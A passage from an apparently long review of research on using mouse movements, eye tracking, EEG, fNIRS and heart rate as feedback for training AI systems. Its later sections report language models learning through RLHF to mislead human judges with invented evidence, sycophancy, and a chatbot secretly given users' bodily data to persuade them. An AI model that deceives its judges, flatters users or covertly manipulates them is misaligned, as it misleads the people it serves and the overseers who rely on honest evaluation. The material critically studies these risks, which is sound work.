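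Gaze contributed less than the mouse. Adding it to the mouse data raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about ten comparisons, which is close to the margin of error. Gaze helped most with short answers. With longer ones, people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, so the mouse largely followed their eyes. Most websites can already record mouse movements without a camera, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might do so without users' consent.

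The signals were much worse at predicting scores for single answers. The forest explained about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, that would put about 57% of pairs in the right order. The researchers suggest this is because workers used the scale differently from one another and seldom changed their score within a session. A chatbot that gives one answer at a time would require this harder kind of prediction.

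### Length, position and the act of voting

The mouse and eye measures may have predicted people's preferences partly because they reflected the length of the answers. People often prefer longer answers, and longer answers take more time to scroll through. One of the random forest's measures was the last character a person had reached, which equals the answer's length for anyone who finishes it. The forest also used the lengths themselves and gave them little weight, but this does not rule out length, because a random forest divides weight among measures that carry the same information. Chang and colleagues report no forest that used only answer length, which would be the simplest check.

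The layout also affected workers' attention. They read the left answer faster than the right one. On the right they concentrated on the opening words, while on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. These habits undermine the claim in *Seeing Eye to AI* that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires, "does not suffer from human biases". The researchers randomly assigned chatbots to the two sides, so position should not favour a particular chatbot, but a general tendency to prefer one side might still raise a model's accuracy. The results do not include the accuracy of always choosing the left or always choosing the right.

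The recordings may also include eye and mouse movements that people made while voting. The rating questions were below the answers, and workers had to use the mouse to respond. Someone who has decided that the left answer is better may glance back at it, or move the pointer across it, while recording that choice. The researchers estimated when workers were voting or typing and left those periods out of some measures, but other measures covered the whole session. As with the images, the fairest test would use only the period before the person began to vote.

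It is also unclear how well the model would work for new users. Chang and colleagues divided their data into five parts and tested on each in turn, but they do not report keeping each worker's comparisons in the same part. If they did not, a model could learn a worker's habits from some comparisons and use them to predict others. The risk is considerable because 27 people completed 80% of the tasks and their reading habits differed greatly: some read steadily to the end, some went back and forth, and some hardly read the answers at all. Adding an input that identified which of the five most active workers had produced a recording did not improve the forest's predictions, which slightly reduces this concern.

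### Training language models on the predictions

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the predicted preferences could improve a chatbot. They first trained eight small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the chatbots' answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 new questions on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

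| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' own votes | 0.11 |
| Model trained on text | 0.12 |
| Forest with gaze but no mouse | 0.11 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Forest with mouse but no gaze | 0.35 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The forest that used only mouse movements produced nearly three times the gain from text, although it had predicted votes slightly less accurately than the forest that used both signals. The researchers suggest that the forest with both signals had learned from noise in the gaze data. If so, the accuracy of vote predictions did not reliably show which signal would train the best chatbot.

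The researchers used different training methods for the mouse movements and for the votes those movements were meant to predict, which may partly explain why the mouse movements seem to work better in the table. With the forests, they used a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. The votes came without any measure of confidence, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them. Asking workers how strongly they preferred an answer would have made the comparison fairer.

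Models trained on the mouse signal wrote shorter answers, averaging about 203 words or word pieces, compared with 229 before training. This is the best evidence in the study against the suspicion that mouse movements only reflect answer length.

Whether users would like the new answers better is less certain, because another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored them. Claude and Gemma had agreed with the workers only 53% and 55% of the time. If GPT-4.1 mini agreed with them no more often, which is possible, its higher scores would be weak evidence of what the workers would have preferred. The researchers therefore paid people to check the facts online and then judge answers to 30 questions from Llama 3.2 3B, one of the eight models. After training with the forest that used both signals, the new answer got the higher overall score in 37% of judgements and the lower one in 15%. With the text-based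 model, the figures were 25% and 32%. These results are encouraging, and because the judges had checked the facts, they are evidence about quality as well as approval. But they come from one small model and only 30 questions, and the judges did not rate the mouse-only version that had scored highest.

### Every round needs new readers

During training, a chatbot produces many new answers, which an ordinary preference model can score in seconds without anyone reading them. Chang and colleagues' forest cannot do this, because it needs a record of someone's mouse or eye movements over each answer. The researchers acknowledge that every round of RLHF would therefore require showing users the new answers and recording their movements again. If a person took a minute to compare two answers, 100,000 comparisons would take almost 1,700 hours.

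A company with millions of users might record that much reading every day at little cost. But it would have to wait for the recordings and show users a half-trained chatbot's clumsy answers. Users would also normally see one answer at a time, and the signals predicted scores poorly in that setting.

Alternatively, a developer could use the recordings to label one large batch of answers, then train an ordinary text-based preference model on the labels. That model could score new answers without any readers, but its scores would be affected by whatever had influenced the labels, including the length of the answers and their position on the screen. The developer would also have to show that the model worked better than one trained on the same number of clicks.

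## Brain signals as feedback for AI agents and language models

Eye tracking shows which words a reader is looking at. EEG can also show how the reader reacts at a particular moment, including when something strikes them as wrong. Engineers most often use the error-related potential for this. They have used it mainly to train robots and game-playing programs, whose mistakes are easy to see, and have only recently tried brain signals on language models.

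### What sets off an error-related potential

When people see a machine do something they think is a mistake, the voltage measured on their scalp dips and then rises. The review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) puts the dip at 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and the rise at 200 to 500. These changes can be as small as two millionths of a volt, and blinks, muscle tension and other brain activity easily hide them. The clean curve in the review is an average of 185 trials from one person, which reduces random noise about fourteenfold, but a feedback system has to work from a single trial.

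A classifier learns from examples to detect when a person has seen an error. People watch a machine make right and wrong moves while electrodes record their brain signals. Software cuts the recording into segments of a second or two, each lined up with a move, and filters out very slow and very fast changes in voltage. A small neural network then learns which waveforms, at which electrodes, tend to follow wrong moves. Given a new segment, it estimates the probability that the person has just seen an error.

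The brain's response depends on what the person expected. Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a reader believes this too, the recording should show no response to the mistake. If the chatbot correctly says Canberra, the same reader's brain may respond as if to an error.

A classifier may also mistake pleasant surprises for errors. Rare or surprising events produce a positive wave after about 300 milliseconds, called the P300 or P3, which overlaps in time with the rise in the error-related potential. A woman who learns from a chatbot that the tax office owes her money would probably show this wave, even though she is delighted. A classifier trained only on responses to robots' mistakes and routine moves has had no examples from which to learn the difference between good and bad surprises.

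Engineers have used the P300, or a wave like it, as both positive and negative feedback. Poole and Lee describe experiments by Wirth and others that treated the P300 as positive feedback because it helped to distinguish a simulated robot reaching its goal from one only moving closer to it. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used a similar wave as a penalty. They recorded the brain signals of 20 people in a driving simulator as the car in front braked without warning, and trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether the brain response would be large. The higher the predicted probability of a large response, the more they reduced a self-driving program's reward. They report that this made the program better at avoiding collisions.

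The penalty makes sense for driving, where most surprises are hazards, but it would teach a chatbot to avoid surprising users with good news as well as with mistakes. One clear advantage of the design is that once the network can predict the brain response from the scene, the program can train without new brain recordings.

Viewers' expectations also change as an agent trains. The P300 is larger for rarer events, and early in training an agent gets most things wrong. If the error-related potential behaves the same way, viewers' reactions to errors would be weakest at this stage, when the agent has most to learn from them.

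### Turning a brain response into a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The simplest scheme rewards only success and penalises collisions. Engineers call this a sparse reward. An untrained agent learns very little from it, because a robot arm that moves almost at random rarely puts a can in the right place. A dense reward scores every step, but someone has to design it for each task.

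Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials to supplement a sparse reward. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past four obstacles. A classifier used the brain signals to estimate p, the probability that a person had perceived an error, and the arm received 1 − p in addition to the sparse reward. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% with the sparse reward alone and 54% with a dense reward.

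Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula so that an uncertain classifier has no effect:

feedback = 0.5 − p

total reward = task reward + α × feedback

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, the arm loses 0.09 points when the probability is 0.8, gains 0.09 when it is 0.2, and stays the same when it is 0.5.

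| Feedback weight (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

A weight of 0.5 on the brain signal was too high. The arm had the fewest collisions but succeeded less often than with no brain signal. In the earlier experiment, the highest of the three weights tested, 0.7, worked best. The two formulas differ, so the weights are not strictly comparable, but a developer would have to search for a good value on each new task.

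The gain in success rate from 22% to 37% is also uncertain, because it comes from the best of five weights and success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. In the reported figures, only a weight of 0.3 reduced collisions, and only slightly, although Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate weights reduced them.

### Whose reactions trained the robot

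Nobody watched either simulated arm learn, although an illustration in the first paper shows someone in an EEG cap watching a robot arm at work. The brain recordings came from a public dataset, published in 2019, of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier study. Software played the recordings back as if they were live. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the first experiment, says the recordings served to "simulate streaming human feedback".

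An old recording cannot be a reaction to a new movement, so something had to match the two, and neither paper explains how. If the software played the recordings in sequence whatever the arm did, the feedback was unrelated to the arm's movements and could not have taught it which were better. The improvement would then need some other explanation. The alternative is that a rule in the simulation decided whether each movement was an error and fetched a recording of the same kind:

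movement → rule's verdict → old recording → classifier's estimate → reward

Each step in this chain can lose information about the movement, but none after the first can add any. The rule would have supplied the judgement, and the brain recordings would only have made it noisier. The experiments would still show that a robot can learn from feedback that is often wrong, but not that people's reactions taught it anything. Rewarding the arm directly according to the rule, and then according to shuffled recordings, would help settle which explanation is right.

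The arm with brain feedback took less direct routes than the arm with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to people's implicit wish for robots to keep clear of obstacles. The reuse of recordings also undermines this explanation, because the 12 people never saw these obstacles. The arm with the sparse reward took equally indirect routes without brain feedback.

Luo and others tested the idea with live reactions, in an experiment that Poole and Lee describe. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour and silently decided which was better. The computer then picked one at random, and an error-related potential in the person's brain signals indicated that it had picked the other one. This is an ingenious way to get a preference from an error signal, because the person's own choice determines which pick they will react to as an error. The classifier was right only 67% of the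 time, yet the agents learned almost as well as those that had explicit feedback. However, the person still had to judge every pair, so the method only saved them from pressing a button to report their choice.

### Why a poor classifier can still help

A learning agent repeats similar moves thousands of times, so a classifier's random mistakes average out, as they do across many readers. If a classifier recognises 65% of good moves and 65% of bad ones, comparing one reading of each would put the good move above the bad one 65% of the time, counting ties as half. With 25 independent readings of each, that would rise to about 99%.

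Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, though the task reward helps. If viewers reacted to every sudden movement, their feedback alone might teach an arm to drift gently around the table and never touch the can. But that arm would never earn the reward for success. The brain signal only has to steer the arm towards its first few successes, after which the task reward can guide it. In another experiment in Poole and Lee's review, Xu and others therefore steadily reduced the weight of the brain signal during training, which also reduced the influence of any bias in it.

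The classifier must be accurate enough for brain feedback to help. According to the review, Akinola and others found that the feedback generally helped a simulated robot to navigate when the classifier's accuracy was above 65%. Below that, results were mixed, and they were worst near 60%. Wang and others later got improvements at 55–60% with an agent that requested feedback only when its confidence in an action was low, and stored the highest-confidence feedback separately.

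The effect of a noisy brain signal on a chatbot's training depends largely on whether there is a task reward. A maths problem with a known answer provides one, so the signal could only speed up or slow down learning. Career advice has no such reward, so the brain signal alone would have to define success, and training would preserve any biases it had. Poole and Lee note that even for Xu's much simpler games, it is unclear how the method would perform without a task reward.

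### Reading an agent's performance from blood flow

Researchers at Tufts University tried fNIRS, the light-based measure of blood oxygen. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 25 people watched or controlled an agent in three simulated tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags, and steering a bird through gaps between pipes. When people only watched, the agent played well until a randomly chosen moment, then badly for the rest of the attempt. The researchers trained classifiers on the fNIRS data to label the agent's play as either good or bad, or as good, mediocre or terrible.

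They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a classifier's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it detects).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent plays badly in 50 of 100 segments, and the classifier flags 60 segments as bad, 36 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 score is about 0.65. The researchers' two-class models came close to that F1 score when tested on people whose data was also used in training. The table's scores for new people are averages over the six combinations of task and role.

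| F1 score | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People the model had learned from | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |

For new people, the models did no better than guessing. Calibrating them on a fifth of each new person's data raised the scores slightly above chance. The increase was about 0.06 for two classes and 0.12 for three. The reported gains of 17% and 41% are relative to the low scores before calibration, and averaging the published two-class scores gives a gain nearer 13%.

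The scores for familiar people may also be too high. The software analysed windows of five to seven seconds that moved forward by only one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. The researchers do not report keeping neighbouring windows together when they divided the data for training and testing. If they did not, a model could have scored well by matching test windows to overlapping windows from its training data. The results for a finer measure are consistent with this. That measure scored how far each action strayed from what ten near-optimal agents would have done. The models explained about 80% of its variation in familiar people, but in new people they explained 1% in the most successful condition, or 23% after calibration.

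The labels described how well the agent was playing by the researchers' own standard, not what participants thought. They applied to every moment after the agent began to play badly, even if the viewer had not noticed yet. When participants had the controls, the labels described their own play, so a classifier could have detected the strain of losing. The study therefore tests whether brain activity follows output quality in tasks where anyone can see a crash, and does not measure approval. A serious error in a chatbot's answer may look exactly like a fact, so there is much less reason to expect a reader's brain activity to follow the answer's quality.

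### A language model and twelve readers of film reviews

In the workshop paper *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) tuned a language model on preferences derived partly from EEG. The recordings came from a public dataset in which 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews. The readers had to work out whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral. They did not compare sentences or say which they liked.

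The method had three steps:

1. The researchers turned existing labels into preferences. Any positive sentence counted as better than any neutral or negative one.
2. They trained a decoder, built on Llama 3 8B, to give the "better" sentence the higher score. It received the text together with the EEG recorded while people looked at each word.
3. They used the decoder's choices between other sentences to tune GPT-2 Large, an old and small language model, with direct preference optimisation.

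The decoder picked the positive sentence in 79.3% of pairs from the text alone and in 82.9% with the EEG added. With random numbers in place of the EEG, its accuracy fell to 75.4%. This suggests that the EEG contained useful information, but random numbers are a weak control. Real EEG from the wrong sentence would be a stricter one. The researchers split the data by sentence rather than by reader, so the result does not show whether the decoder would work for anyone other than the twelve readers in the study.

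After tuning, GPT-2 wrote more positive film reviews, as judged by GPT-4o and a sentiment classifier. It did about as well as versions tuned on human ratings or on the choices of the text-only decoder. The similar result with the text-only decoder means that the extra accuracy from the EEG made little or no difference to the finished model.

Writing positive text is also a much narrower goal than writing good text. In one test, the model had to continue the start of a scathing review, which asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film to make its point. The tuned model answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise what followed. This counts as a success by the researchers' measure, although it contradicts the start of the review. Someone deciding what to watch needs to know which films are bad. Harada and Oseki acknowledge that they tested only sentiment and that more open-ended tasks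 may give different results.

### Verdicts that people gave themselves

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring approval. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images, shown with the descriptions used to generate them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best classifier predicted their answers from EEG with 81% accuracy, on data with equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied answers.

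Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press and declined as the press approached, which suggests that the classifier was not simply detecting the finger getting ready to move. A more serious concern is that the researchers had people rate every image twice and discarded the images whose two ratings differed. This removed the close calls, where a preference model most needs help. Many of the descriptions also set requirements that an image could plainly fail, such as a number of objects, so dissatisfaction often coincided with a visible error. The 81% accuracy also doesn't show that brain signals add information, since a model given only the description and the image might predict many of the same verdicts.

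Zhang and colleagues give a better reason than most for using brain signals instead of simply asking people what they think. They want to help people who have clear preferences but cannot easily speak or type, such as some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. For these users, even a slow and fallible brain signal could be a great improvement. However, the ten volunteers were healthy, with an average age of 21.5. The classifier learned from their button presses, so a user who cannot press buttons would need another way to supply examples if the classifier had to be calibrated for them.

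### Compared with sweat and heart rate

The main advantage of EEG is speed. An error-related potential is over within about half a second, the time it takes to read two words. A skin response can take six seconds to appear, and fNIRS is also slow because blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond. Combined with an eye tracker, EEG could in principle link a reaction to one phrase in an answer, as Zander Labs hopes to do. EEG can also register attention to something at the edge of a person's vision, which an eye tracker misses.

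Precise timing helps only when a fault has a precise location, as a wrong date does. If an essay never gets to the point, readers don't notice the fault at any single word, and someone may discover that a recipe was wrong only when the cake fails to rise.

EEG also shares some of the practical problems of autonomic signals. Systems usually work better after calibration to each user, and movement is at least as much of a problem as it is for autonomic signals, because electrical activity from muscles can mask the brain's. fNIRS is less sensitive to movement but not immune to it. The researchers had favourable conditions, with seated volunteers and caps of 32 or 64 electrodes, whereas focus headphones can make contact only around the ears. Even so, Zhuang and colleagues had to exclude 12 of their 32 drivers because the virtual-reality headset made them sick or they were not paying enough attention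 to the road.

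## Systems that adapt to the body: pleasing a person and serving them well

Most of the experiments so far recorded reactions to outputs that researchers had fixed beforehand. A system that adapts to the body changes its next output in response to the last reading. A developer can also train it to produce outputs that raise or lower the signal, which can weaken the signal's link with approval. Calm readers of ordinary answers may mostly be satisfied, but this training favours anything that calms readers, including leaving out bad news. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

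### A persuasive chatbot with hidden sensors

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot data about participants' bodies without telling the participants. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each person picked four statements they had a clear opinion on, about subjects such as social media and the cost of living, and discussed each one aloud with the chatbot for six to eight minutes. The chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, argued the opposite view in replies of at most two sentences.

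In two of the four conversations, the software gave GPT-4 the person's average resting heart rate and pupil size, and how much each had varied since its last message. It also instructed GPT-4 to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, GPT-4 received neither the data nor the instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the experimenter told them about the sensing, and one of each afterwards.

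| Result | Without bodily data | With bodily data |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1–7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Opinion moved towards the chatbot's | 12 of 46 conversations | 25 of 47 conversations |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot's | 6 of 46 conversations | 6 of 47 conversations |
| Replies containing a question mark | 92% | 68% |

Once people knew about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so something else may have caused the drop. Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's view when it had bodily data, and the researchers found no clear evidence that disclosure changed this effect.

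These results don't show that the chatbot knew what anyone was feeling. In an earlier test, four researchers judged whether replies had been adapted to a person's emotion. They said yes in 251 of 252 judgements when GPT-4 had both the data and the instructions, and in 38 of 252 when it had only the instructions. Wei and colleagues state that this shows the replies differed observably, not that GPT-4 inferred emotions accurately. The data would also have been hard to interpret, because talking and time pressure could both have affected participants' heart rate, whatever they thought of the argument. Each measurement included the time when they were speaking, and they had to reply within 50 seconds, with a flashing red light marking the limit.

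The chatbot may have become more persuasive simply because its style changed. With bodily data, it asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions. The study did not test the same instructions with someone else's data, which might have changed the chatbot's style in the same way, so it can't show whether the participant's own signals mattered.

On either explanation, bodily data can change what a chatbot writes and how people respond without measuring approval. Participants rated how persuasive the chatbot was, which is different from whether they approved of what it wrote. One participant found its points quite valid but did not change their mind. People also reported slightly more negative feelings when the chatbot had bodily data, but no significant difference in pleasantness or arousal. If a shop's chatbot sold more headphones after it gained access to customers' pulses, the sales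 would show that it had influenced customers, but not that they thought its advice was good.

Telling users about the sensors may not be enough to protect them. One participant who knew about the sensing said they still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the data. Wei and colleagues recommend showing people when a system is using their data, and offering a mode that removes both the data and the instructions to act on it. *Who gets to say how you feel* describes a further safeguard, in which a system stops and asks when it is uncertain or about to act against a user's stated preferences. That would give users more control but also bring back the questions that sensors were supposed to make unnecessary.

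### Students who learned more and felt they had learned less

A signal that tracked approval perfectly would still be no better a guide to quality than approval itself. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found a case where approval and quality moved in opposite directions. They randomly split students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two classes. Each group had one lecture and one active class, in opposite orders, and 149 students took part.

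In the active classes, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the lectures, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and filled in the answers. Both used the same slides, handouts and solutions. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow bell curves, a random student from an active class would outscore a random student from a lecture about 63% of the time, but the lecture student would report more learning about 65% of the time.

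The researchers suggest that students took the effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly. Of 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 described frustration and confusion. All but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow.

The study used no sensors, but a frown sensor would probably also have given the lectures a better score, because the frowning muscle tightens with effort. Researchers who validate a sensor only against people's opinions could therefore find that its readings match the questionnaire answers and miss that neither reflects how much people learned.

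Opinions can also improve with time. In Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers says that overall evaluations rose in the Harvard courses his team changed to active learning. A sensor worn during the first difficult class would have recorded only the initial reaction. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and Summerfield argue that AI should balance people's immediate well-being with their long-term autonomy. A sensor measurement taken while someone reads an answer is mainly evidence about their immediate well-being.

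People don't always undervalue what is good for them. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, in which active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and students' sense of how much they had learned by 0.56. These students had already experienced team-based learning, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two, so the sessions may have involved less struggle. A smaller study, *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), linked an active workshop to more knowledge and confidence but not to higher satisfaction. A developer therefore can't correct for effort with a fixed rule, such as always adding points for answers that people find hard.

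### What happens when developers train on approval

A lecturer who relied on student ratings might gradually drop the difficult exercises. RLHF can push a chatbot in the same direction much faster, because it adjusts the model after thousands of scored answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in an influential paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

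Training raised the share of outputs that people accepted as correct by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the outputs' actual correctness. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
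| Programs, score for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether outputs were correct, the models gave correct outputs more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the size of these effects. They report that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the preference model scoring the answers had no access to the stories. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training could mainly reward answers that sounded right. With full stories, a newer language model and some other changes,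 accuracy on the story questions rose from 49% to 72% during training. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they cut the text again but kept the newer model.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism makes the 2024 results weak evidence about well-designed RLHF, but the faulty setup still shows what training can do when the score contains little information about correctness. A chatbot trained on readers' pulses could have a similar problem, because a pulse is connected to the facts only through the reader, who may not know them.

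Other work supports a more limited concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and vague "weasel words".

But people do not simply reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader compare how agreeable people's preferred and rejected answers were in three large datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the grader most often rated the two equally agreeable. In many cases agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

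The margin depended heavily on how the votes were collected. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, but only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, for which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. HUMAINE, Prolific's separate voting project, found only a small advantage for flattery. Approval is therefore a flawed guide to quality, but developers can make it a better one by changing whom they ask and what they ask about.

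### A system trained to keep readers calm

Suppose, as an invented example, that two properties of an answer determine how calm a reader is:

calm = 0.3 × quality − 0.6 × difficulty

Good answers calm the reader, and difficult ones stress the reader twice as much. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can afford to retire at 60. Answer A works through his pension, tax and likely care costs. Answer B pleasantly tells him that many people retire at 60 and that he should make a budget.

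| Answer | Quality | Difficulty | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |

A system that chose the answer that left him calmer would give him B, although A is better. With this formula, removing one point of difficulty raises calm as much as adding two points of quality. Cutting an explanation that made the answer one point harder would therefore raise his calm, as long as the answer lost less than two points of quality.

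Calm could still look like a useful signal before training. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, if quality and difficulty vary by the same amount and are unrelated, ranking answers by calm would put 65% of pairs in the right order of quality. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, because better answers are usually more thorough, the figure would be 41%, worse than guessing. A developer who tested the sensor on film recommendations might get a good result, then find that it made the chatbot's financial advice worse.

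Similar reasoning applies to ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a result by Shapira and others that RLHF can make a model more sycophantic if, among the answers it already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to have a higher learned reward, and less sycophantic if they tend to have a lower one. In the calm example, training would initially lower quality if the correlation between quality and difficulty was above 0.5, and raise it if the correlation was below 0.5.

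More data would only make the system pick the worse answer more reliably. Suppose each reading also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single reader would appear calmer with B than with A about 58% of the time. The average reading across 100 readers would appear calmer with B about 98% of the time.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same argument about ratings and concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the tendency towards sycophancy. That seems right for more data of the same kind, but it is too pessimistic about other kinds of data, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results varied a lot with how people were asked.

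### Measuring difficulty separately

If the developer knew how difficult each answer was, the formula could be rearranged:

quality = (calm + 0.6 × difficulty) / 0.3

This gives 2 for A and 1 for B, which is the right order. The developer could estimate difficulty by asking readers how hard an answer was to follow, or by timing them.

The correction doubles any error in the difficulty estimate. If the developer underestimated A's difficulty by half a point, A's estimated quality would fall to 1, the same as B's. The correction also requires the right weights, which may differ between people and between subjects. To find them, the developer would need a set of answers whose quality experts had checked independently. If the developer used readers' own ratings, the formula would estimate approval rather than quality, and it would have the same weaknesses as the physics students' ratings.

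Training could raise even the corrected score without improving the answers. If the developer measured difficulty by reading time, a chatbot could earn a higher score by padding its answers, because each point of apparent difficulty that did not disturb the reader would add two points of estimated quality. The correction would also account only for difficulty, so if flattery calmed readers, it would still raise the score until someone measured that too. Measuring difficulty separately would therefore help most if developers kept checking the trained chatbot's new answers against experts' judgements.

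### Whether bodily signals could catch what ratings miss

Supporters of sensors can fairly reply that ratings have the same problems. TIME reports a study in which people rated flattering AI answers as higher in quality and wanted more of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no preference, because people make up an opinion on the spot or interpret the question differently. Removing highly inconsistent raters from the data changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

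A bodily signal could be useful even if it were no more accurate than a rating, as long as its errors were different. For example, a reader might approve of an answer she hadn't understood, while her brow or eye movements showed that she was struggling. The developer could then ask an expert to check the answer. This is a more modest use of sensors than replacing ratings, and it doesn't require the signal to measure approval.

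There is some evidence that bodily signals could reveal confusion. Breathing and the frowning muscle respond to mental effort, and in the image study, frequent switching of gaze was associated with low confidence. But those experiments did not test whether the signals reveal misunderstandings that readers fail to report. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this might be hard. People accepted far more of the wrong programs after the model was trained, yet they spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before training, and such a small difference would be a weak warning sign. On the story questions, people used the full three minutes both before and after training. After training, they were more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right, and a sensor is unlikely to detect doubt in people who are certain.

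The case is weaker for flattery, because praise may affect bodily signals as much as it affects ratings. A sensor would help only if some people rated flattering answers highly while reacting to them with irritation or unease.

One project claims that the body can react before a problem shows up in the text. *Preliminary Findings* describes a session in which an AI confidently denied something that a researcher had physical evidence for. The researcher's autonomic signals reportedly changed about six measurement intervals before an automated measure of the conversation's meaning did. This is weak support, because the timing comes from a single session and the project compared the signals with a text measure, not with the researcher's own opinion. The researcher already had the evidence and could presumably have said that the AI was wrong.

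A warning signal of this kind would also be most useful if developers kept it out of training. If they rewarded a chatbot for avoiding signs of confusion in readers, it could learn to explain more clearly, but it could also learn to make mistakes that readers don't notice.
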